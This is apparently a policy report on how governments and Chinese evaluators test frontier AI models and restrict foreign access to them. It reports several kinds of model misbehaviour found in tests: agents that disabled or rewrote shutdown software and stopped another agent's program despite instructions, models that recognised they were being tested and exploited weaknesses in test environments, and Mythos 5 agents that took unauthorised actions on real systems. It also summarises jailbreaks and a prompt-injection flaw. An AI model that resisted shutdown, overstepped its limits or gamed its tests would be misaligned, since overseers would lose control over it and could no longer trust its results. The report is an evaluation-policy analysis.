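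In July the members turned to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, which tested two models on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. This was slightly better than in the other languages overall, but not for every model or type of risk. One model's highest rate of safe behavior in any language was about 57%, and the other's was about 35%. An earlier exercise on conversation recorded rates as high as 99%, although with different models and topics.

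Two other models acted as judges, and people who spoke the languages checked their verdicts. The judges disagreed with the humans about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. Several of the R1 studies had relied on judges of this kind. An error that large could easily hide a real difference between two models, or create a false one between two countries' tests.

Britain led the work on cybersecurity. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on the public benchmarks Cybench and Intercode. They first used identical settings, then each varied different ones. One model became less accurate as the testers raised its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, while the other's accuracy hardly changed. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the virtual machines affected 13 to 40% of the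 tasks the models failed and may have lowered the models' scores.

These results show how sensitive scores are to a tester's choices, but not how closely the institutes would agree if each ran the whole test alone. Outsiders can't compare the results with their own because the Network labeled the models with letters instead of names.

CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests, which the Network published on February 13, 2026. The list came out of a meeting in San Diego the previous December. The open questions included what evaluators should share, how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it, and what to prioritise when time and money are short. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions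 in AI measurement* (2026), members have since written papers on all three. Singapore's paper, on testing systems, recommends combining fixed rules, model judges and human reviewers. France's, on priorities, recommends first working out which decision a test should inform, and starting with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. The members have yet to agree on guidance for agent tests such as ExploitBench and The Last Ones.

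### What a foreign tester can repeat

An open model's score on a public benchmark is the easiest finding to reproduce. 日本時事新聞 reports that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours. If a state had classified GLM-5.2's score, a competent laboratory abroad could probably have reproduced it to within a few points for a similar sum.

Agreement on such a score doesn't prove that it measures what people think. The Japanese institute pointed out that GLM-5.3's training data might have included published analyses of the 41 flaws, or even exploits for them. The test also runs V8 by itself, without the other protections of a real browser. Both problems affect every laboratory that uses ExploitBench. The judgement that GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.6 on short tasks is more reliable than any single score, because CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular reached it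 with different sets of tasks. It is equally easy to confirm that GLM-5.2 will help write exploits.

Private test questions are a bigger obstacle. Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that the model performed significantly below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs between programming languages. If a foreign laboratory wrote a similar test and got a different result, it would not know whether the difference came from the model or the questions. CAISI's biology questions are also private, and they measure whether a model complies and how detailed its answers are, but not whether the answers are accurate. Checking the accuracy of GLM-5.2's answers would require biologists as well as computers.

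Closed models are harder to compare between countries. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench at CAISI and 32.6% in Japan, a much wider gap than for GLM-5.2 after the Japanese testers changed their settings. No source attributes the gap to safeguards, but without the developer's help, an institute cannot switch them off to test whether they caused it.

Testing long attacks takes the most skill, because someone has to build a realistic network and keep an agent working in it for millions of tokens. A state could probably keep the result of such a test secret for longer than a benchmark score, though it may soon be out of date. GLM-5.2 had stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones on average, but by July 23 UK AISI and CAISI had seen another Chinese model, Kimi K3, complete the range once in ten attempts. In October, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least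 once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

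## What do Chinese institutions test, and what do they publish?

Chinese evaluators test many of the same models as CAISI and UK AISI, including American ones that their developers do not sell in China. They publish much of this work in English, some of it within weeks of a model's release. Official testing is less open. The main state testing body omits model names from most of its published results, and regulators do not publish the assessments that companies must complete before releasing a chatbot to the public.

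### Who the evaluators are

The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI, started in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which also describes obstacles to its gaining influence. Accounts differ on how official it is. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, calls it China's official counterpart to the foreign institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) more cautiously describes it as the body the government appeared to have put forward. Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) credits experts with founding it. Its Chinese name translates more closely as "research network", which is a fair description.

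The evaluators whose results a foreign reader is most likely to meet have different ties to the state:

| Evaluator | Standing | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Official: a research institute under the industry ministry | Safety ratings of Chinese models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory | Frontier risk reports on Chinese and American models |
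| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Government-backed research institute | A benchmark for frontier risks |
| Fudan University | Academic: a public university in Shanghai | Studies of self-replication |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | A risk monitoring platform; a report on a DeepSeek model |
| Fangcun AI | Independent, with core members from Tsinghua University | Tests of a DeepSeek model |

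The categories overlap. *ForesightSafety Bench*, the benchmark in the third row, is by Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), many of whom also work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. Concordia AI is outside the government but close to the companies whose models it tests. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's report on a DeepSeek model in November 2026. In the same month, Concordia and DeepSeek's competitor Z.ai published a joint guide to managing the risks of open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Three of Concordia's five contributors to that guide also wrote the DeepSeek report, which compares DeepSeek's model with one of Z.ai's. Western evaluators have similar ties, as METR's work inside American companies shows, and Concordia at least discloses its own.

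In late 2024, Fudan researchers reported that open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba could set up working copies of themselves when given suitable tools and told to do so. Both models are now far behind the frontier, so the studies are mainly of historical interest. But they were an early case of a Chinese laboratory announcing a dangerous capability in an American model.

### Shanghai's risk reports

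Shanghai AI Laboratory has run the broadest of these testing programmes. The first edition of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in July 2025, applied a framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia. The report covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and development, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. For each area, the researchers considered where a model is deployed, where the threat comes from and which capability makes the harm possible.

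They then sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk that the framework treats as intolerable. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. On self-replication and strategic deception, most models stayed in the green zone, but some reasoning models were in the yellow. Zones like these are useful to a minister deciding whether to worry, but they don't show how much two green models differ.

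The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) covered 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. The American models were the closed-weight GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4, and Google's open-weight Gemma 3. The team updated five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion.

The team tested hacking uplift, the help a model gives a human attacker, separately from autonomy, an attack the model carries out from start to finish. It measured uplift with puzzles from Cybench, one of the public benchmarks the Network's members used in July 2025. Each model worked on an isolated computer running Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with hacking tools. Models with stronger general reasoning did better and quickly solved easy and moderately difficult puzzles, but they consistently failed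 those that needed a long plan or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they rarely debugged a failed attempt or changed their approach. To measure autonomy, the laboratory added 17 scenarios to its own benchmark, PACEbench, which now has 32 environments.

UK AISI and Irregular later found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. The Shanghai team had reached its conclusion four months before GLM-5.2 came out, about an earlier generation of models that included American ones. That conclusion was soon out of date, because by July 2026 Kimi K3 had completed UK AISI's 32-step range once.

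Other experiments concerned how models go wrong. A model became dishonest even on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5% of its training examples were flawed. Newer reasoning models were much better than earlier generations at changing another model's opinions. Agents that built their own memories and tools picked up unsafe shortcuts, and reminding them about safety gave only superficial protection. Spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to make agents less safe.

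Liu and colleagues also published remedies. One training method made models harder to persuade, cutting the measured shift in their opinions by up to 62.36% without reducing their general abilities. Another pitted an attacking model against a defending one in repeated rounds, and the defenders became better at repairing software flaws. A state that kept the attack results secret would probably keep defences like these secret too.

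The text lists Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral among the model families tested, but none of them appears in the table of 13 models, so the sentence may be left over from the first edition. The table also wrongly classes Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4 as standard models, although both reason before answering. The team wanted to know whether reasoning is associated with particular risks, and misclassifying two strong reasoning models could distort the result.

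### Concordia's monitor

Concordia began testing models at regular intervals because a single report dates quickly. The first report from its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covered the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform tracked models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and was the first in China to concentrate on catastrophic risks. Concordia built it because developers' assessments of their own models follow no common standard and one-off outside tests cannot show a trend. These concerns also apply to the early R1 studies.

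Concordia AI reported the later developments in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The report for the first quarter of 2026, released on May 29, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. On August 12 it announced that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The rise may partly reflect changes made in version 2.0, because new tests can raise an index even when the models stay the same.

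### Two examinations of DeepSeek

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on October 17. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of an agent powered by the model, looking for cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions, evaded human oversight or improperly influenced people. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story, appeared on October 28, eleven days after the release. Testing began on October 4, before the release, presumably with the older versions that Fangcun used for comparison.

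The new model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But after a warning that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. A company that runs the model as an agent can add the same instruction immediately. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere with it. The researchers thought its drive to finish a job could override caution.

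Fangcun received no money, free computing or private access from DeepSeek and used the same programming interface as any customer. An American or Brazilian group could have done the same work. Such a group also had reason to, because in the week after its release the model was the most used on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, where it processed about 33.6 trillion tokens.

A month later, on November 26, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examined a different DeepSeek model in more detail. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, but it did not review the findings and could not veto them. Concordia tested the model with and without system-level safeguards, which it calls "guardrails", and compared it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and an older DeepSeek version.

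V4 Pro 0813 could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on selected biology benchmarks and might help someone troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It had extensive chemistry knowledge but did not match the strongest model tested. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's.

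Its defences were weaker than one might expect from its moderate abilities. Jailbreaks that adapted to its replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The American group FAR.AI had already found a similar weakness to jailbreaks in V4-Pro.

The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The 40% is close to Fangcun's 39%, though Fangcun tested a different model and perhaps used different tests. Neither number is a good predictor of ordinary behaviour, because Fangcun's model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and Concordia often saw the same thing on two well-known benchmarks, one of them about resisting shutdown. Concordia's model also tended to look up answers or exploit weaknesses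 in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

Public assessments of a Chinese model's safety controls by a Chinese group, such as Fangcun's report, are less unusual than the Reuters story suggests, given the China Unicom studies of R1 and Concordia's monitor. It is perhaps more telling that DeepSeek paid for an outside examination and allowed the results to be published, since it had taken eight months to publish its own detailed safety results for R1.

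### What stays unpublished

CAICT has tested models since April 2024, working with an industry alliance that brings companies into the tests. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, summarises the results up to late 2025. In July 2025 CAICT rated nine models from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek on their safety when writing code. Of these 15 models, one was in the best category, "controllable risk", while three were low-risk, nine medium-risk and two high-risk. In 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results.

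Ding found that most of the reported results were anonymised. CAICT disclosed, for instance, that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to induce it, but did not name the model. Withholding the name spares the developer embarrassment but leaves out the fact a customer most needs. Western institutes usually name the model and withhold the method. Chinese academics have sometimes named the model too. Researchers at Peking University showed that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could keep R1 reasoning without end, and the question itself became public.

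Companies' own tests are even harder to find. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the American research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had a result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The total averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include many minor variants that nobody would expect to come with a full report. The companies may also have run tests without publishing the results.

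Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could sway public opinion. In practice, companies complete both before opening a chatbot to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, publishes lists of registered services but not their test results. Outsiders therefore know that a service passed, but not how well it did or which questions it failed.

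The missing results may contain less about dangerous capabilities than a foreign reader would hope. The technical standards behind Chinese AI safety rules treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a content security risk, according to research cited in *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC). This helps to explain why China Unicom's test of R1 included a question about a disputed reef. Official interest is widening, however. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 committed the state to stronger AI risk monitoring and evaluation, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had also begun building a safety benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents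 as fact).

There is little public evidence about official testing for the most dangerous capabilities. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has studied the drafting of the Chinese rules, has said that they do not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", as quoted by ChinAI. A report to the government need not reach anyone else. The public does not know how many such reports exist, what they contain, or whether China's security services secretly test American models.

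Those services do issue public warnings. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about flaws in OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, including one that could let hidden instructions on web pages trick it into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, published guidance titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which became a topic with more than a million views on the social network RedNote, *AI Safety in China #26* reports. This was advice for users and included no scores that scientists could check.

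### American models in Chinese reports

The pre-release filings probably contain little about leading American models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer those models to the public in mainland China. Chinese institutions' findings about these models are therefore more likely to be in the open reports.

Those reports are vague about how the evaluators got access to the models. Liu and colleagues label each model "open-source" or "proprietary" when they introduce it, but do not explain there how a laboratory in Shanghai came to use GPT-5.2 or Claude. Concordia describes its work as black-box testing through programming interfaces, meaning that it saw only the models' inputs and outputs. A Chinese evaluator might use a licensed cloud host, a reseller or a collaborator's account abroad. A developer's terms may forbid some of these routes, which would give an evaluator who used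 a forbidden one a reason not to disclose it.

The omission makes the results harder to interpret, since the host can affect a score. Liu and colleagues give a dated version for GPT-5.2 (December 11, 2025) but not for Claude, Gemini or Grok. Refusals may also lower a model's score, because a Chinese evaluator, unlike CAISI, can't ask an American company to switch off its safeguards. Concordia checked its logs for such refusals, which helps detect them but doesn't show what the model would have done if it hadn't refused.

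Some Chinese publications rely on results from the West. One is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-run body with close ties to the CAC, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Experts from CAICT, Huawei and Alibaba contributed to it, and so did people from Cambridge University and SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2. The report draws on published evaluations and expert assessments, and the sources for its chart of AI progress include Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, both based in the United States. It does not cover military uses. If Western evaluators published less, reports like this would be less informative, in China and elsewhere.

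By mid-February 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed laboratory in a rival country, had published findings about hacking, persuasion and deception by four closed American models. No American rule on classification applied to it. It had finished testing on January 31, 51 days after the date of the GPT-5.2 version it used. Concordia's DeepSeek report also contains a finding about an American product. It rated DeepSeek's model below the best closed-weight model in all five areas of dangerous capability, and the only closed-weight model it names is GPT 5.6 Sol.

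These findings identify the models, the risk areas and many of the benchmarks in enough detail for other scientists to build on them. Anyone can download Cybench and run it again. But a government institute can learn much more with the developer's help. Neither the Shanghai update nor Concordia's published summary shows what an American model can do in biology or hacking with its safeguards removed and specialists working on it for weeks. An American secrecy order could protect such a finding for some time, but the Shanghai update has already made public the general finding that GPT-5.2 can solve moderately hard hacking puzzles.

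## Can a state keep foreign testers away from a model?

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested GPT-5.2 even though OpenAI does not offer it to the public in mainland China. To prevent such tests, a state has to control access to the model, and its power to do so depends on how the developer supplies it. Starting in June 2026, the United States barred foreigners from two new American models for 18 days.

### The ladder of access

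| Form of access | Who abroad can test | What they can learn | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Capabilities, trained refusals, and the effect of removing those refusals | The developer's state, before release only; afterwards, the tester's own state |
| Public service | Any customer the developer accepts | How the product behaves with its filters on | The developer or its home state |
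| Service with system-level safeguards off | Institutes and partners the developer approves | What the model can do without the filters | The developer or its home state |
| Pre-release access | Institutes the developer invites | Flaws and capabilities, while there is still time to act on them | The developer or its home state |
| No release | Normally nobody | Whatever the developer or its government discloses | The developer, by doing nothing |

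Foreign governments have little power to demand the narrower kinds of access. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can by law evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI adds that AI companies are reluctant to let the office in because it is a regulator. Britain relies on voluntary agreements. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the country's AI minister has defended that system without ruling out legislation.

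Britain relied on developers' goodwill for access to models, and this worked well until the summer of 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing when Anthropic announced it in April, and it released its findings six days later. CAISI had a similar arrangement with more companies. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that by early May CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it versions with weakened guardrails.

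### The ban of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and repair software flaws. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could have access to either model, inside or outside the United States.

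Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Checking each customer's passport would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that companies build models into their own tools and agents, through which a foreign employee or contractor may use a model without having an account with its developer.

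Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter relied on section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers exports that might end up with a foreign military-intelligence service, and on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used the power in the 2018 act before, according to an export-control expert in a Reuters story, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026).

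These powers probably do not reach someone who only uses a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that access eventually gives the technology away, because foreign companies use distillation, training their own models on a huge number of another model's answers. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country already excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

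If the essay is right, the government's authority is strongest over the weights, which companies like Anthropic do not give to foreign testers anyway, and weakest over prompts and answers, which are all that many testers need. No regulation names the models as controlled items. The military-intelligence section applies to a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

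### The reason, and what was already public

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern, which the company understood to be about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) also raised concerns, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

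Banning foreigners is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since American criminals can use the jailbreak just as well. The jailbreak also does not explain the ban on Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately supplied with fewer safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether open-weight models had the same capability and whether Commerce had skipped the public notice that the 2018 act requires.

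Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported on June 30 that three other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already signed an open letter supporting its position.

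The government also failed to keep the finding secret. On the evening of the order, Anthropic said publicly that the technique was roughly to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Reuters had seen a copy of Lutnick's confidential letter by the following Monday, and Bloomberg published it on Tuesday. By then, the public had known for two months that Anthropic's most advanced models were good at hacking, partly because of UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview.

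The order also left foreigners free to write about the models. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes clauses that cover sending a model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. None of these clauses covers test results. A laboratory in Seoul that had tested Fable 5 on June 10 and 11 could still publish its findings, though it could not run the test again.

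### Which foreign testers lost access

The order applied to foreign organisations as well as individuals, so under its terms, no foreign institute could use either model without a licence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) includes non-American safety institutes among those affected. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days.

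Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, 2026). It is hard to establish when UK AISI's own access stopped and restarted. A minister told Parliament in January that the British government refuses to give a running commentary on which models are being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). UK AISI had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, along with the US government and several private groups.

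Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. For a few days, then, British government scientists were barred from a model that British engineers at approved American firms could use.

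On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised American agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. When the controls ended, the company was still working with the government to give its other Project Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, access to Mythos 5. According to Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, Lutnick warned that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

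By late July, UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 with reduced safeguards. In runs between July 25 and 28, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions as agents crossed the boundaries of their tests and reached real systems. Britain could not have discovered this about Mythos 5 if the ban had still been in force.

### GLM-5.2, and why nobody can recall weights

On June 13, the day after Lutnick's letter, the Chinese company Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers. On June 16 it posted the weights for anyone to download. Outside testers published benchmark results the same day, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, and within a week the model led the public rankings of open models. Z.ai must have trained a model of this size before Lutnick wrote his letter, although some commentators saw the timing of the release as a deliberate response to the ban.

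The weights of GLM-5.2 are a 1.51-terabyte file (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*), which takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. The copy runs without contacting Z.ai and does not expire, and its owner can copy it again without loss of quality. The MIT licence permits all of this, so a government that wanted the copies back would have to make possession illegal and then find them on private machines in countries that may not have agreed to help.

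Officials can count physical goods, and inspectors can track a machine by its serial number. Export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. A closed model has a chokepoint of a kind, because every prompt goes through servers that the developer or a licensed host controls. Anthropic could therefore switch off Fable 5 worldwide in one evening and fix the flaw Amazon had found. If someone finds a similar flaw in GLM-5.2, Z.ai can repair its own service and publish a better version, but it cannot change the copies people already have.

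One partial remedy is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the published model never learns it. UK AISI assessed this method on open-weight protein models in October and found that it worked but might not last if someone trained the model further.

States keep some leverage over open models through hardware. The full version of GLM-5.2 needs more than 1.5 terabytes of memory just to hold its weights, so a student can't run it on a laptop, but a university or someone renting a server can. Restricting access to chips can reduce the number of people who test such a model, but it has less effect on a developer with its own suppliers. Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*.

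### What restrictions can achieve

Testing GLM-5.2 did not show foreign testers what Fable 5 could do. CAISI and UK AISI both found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched an Anthropic model from February on short hacking tasks, so the ban did keep outsiders from something they could not get elsewhere. The delay was only eighteen days, but a longer ban could have kept them waiting until an open model caught up. In July, UK AISI estimated that this takes four to seven months for cyber capabilities. A government can use that time to warn hospitals and banks and get flaws repaired.

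Even when Fable 5 is on sale, an ordinary customer can learn only a limited amount about it. Its filters block many requests about cybersecurity and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, so a foreign laboratory that tests the public product on hacking tasks may partly be measuring the older model. Users now get a notice when this happens. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* reports that in its first days Fable 5 also silently limited its answers to people suspected of trying to copy its technology, and that Anthropic apologised for this on June 11. To find out what the model can do without its filters, a tester needs either Anthropic's help or a very good jailbreak. Before the launch, teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

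Restrictions matter most for models that are not on general sale, and a government may not need a formal order to enforce them. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let UK AISI test the model before launch, although it gave similar American organisations access (IT Pro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports later that month that neither company would let the institute test its new models. In these accounts, no export control was in force against either company's models. A British scientist who is refused such a model can't buy an account or download a copy, and has to wait for the company to change its mind or for a comparable model to appear.

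Keeping UK AISI out also has drawbacks for the United States. The British institute has £360 million in government funding, while CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared emergency. If UK AISI cannot test a model, American officials also lose an independent check on CAISI's work. The Japanese institute's trouble with GLM-5.3 showed how badly a competent tester can go wrong when working alone.

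### The commercial objection

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, objected to the restrictions for a different reason. Trump had declared a year earlier that America was in a global AI race and would win it by favouring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," Sacks wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Trump's pro-AI divide* (2026). By then the White House had also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company had agreed to a staged release. Sacks's supporters feared Washington would slow American companies while their Chinese competitors carried on. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said progress had come from companies constantly overtaking one another. Others in the industry welcomed a role for government but wanted published rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

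Some of the evidence for a lost lead is weaker than it sounds. Chinese models held several of the top places on the marketplace OpenRouter that June, but Axios links their rise to customers trying to cut costs, which would have continued without any ban. Axios also cites two security evaluations as showing that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity, but the British and American government tests published in July do not support that for GLM-5.2.

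The longer-term risk, that restrictions could drive customers to models any foreign laboratory can test without permission, is more plausible. A foreign bank or ministry that lost Fable 5 overnight has good reason to prefer a model nobody can switch off. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards open weights and national models, and notes that a group of British companies has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" one. If enough customers switch, more of the important models will be open to foreign testing. American policy also encourages the use of open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants the world to adopt American open-source AI, and the White House has excluded open-weight models from its voluntary security testing, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

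### Beijing's own restrictions

China has reportedly considered moving in the opposite direction. *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door* (Park, 2026) contrasts the release of GLM-5.2 by Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, with official interest in restricting open access to Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so no such policy had stopped the company from releasing its leading models by then. In October the commerce ministry published a draft list of AI technologies that would need export approval.

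Beijing could order Z.ai to keep its next model's weights in China and sell access only through a supervised service, or only to customers in the country. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking anyone in China. To test the next model, it would need an account and would have to rely on a Chinese company to switch the filters off. These limits would not affect GLM-5.2, since copies are already abroad. They would also come at the expense of China's influence, because other countries use its open models. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, according to RUSI, and Singapore has built its national AI programme on them.

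## What do governments classify when they test commercial models?

A government that can't keep foreigners away from a model can still classify what its own testers learn about it. The United States has classified findings about nuclear weapons the longest, and in June 2026 President Trump extended the practice to findings about hacking.

### Restricted Data

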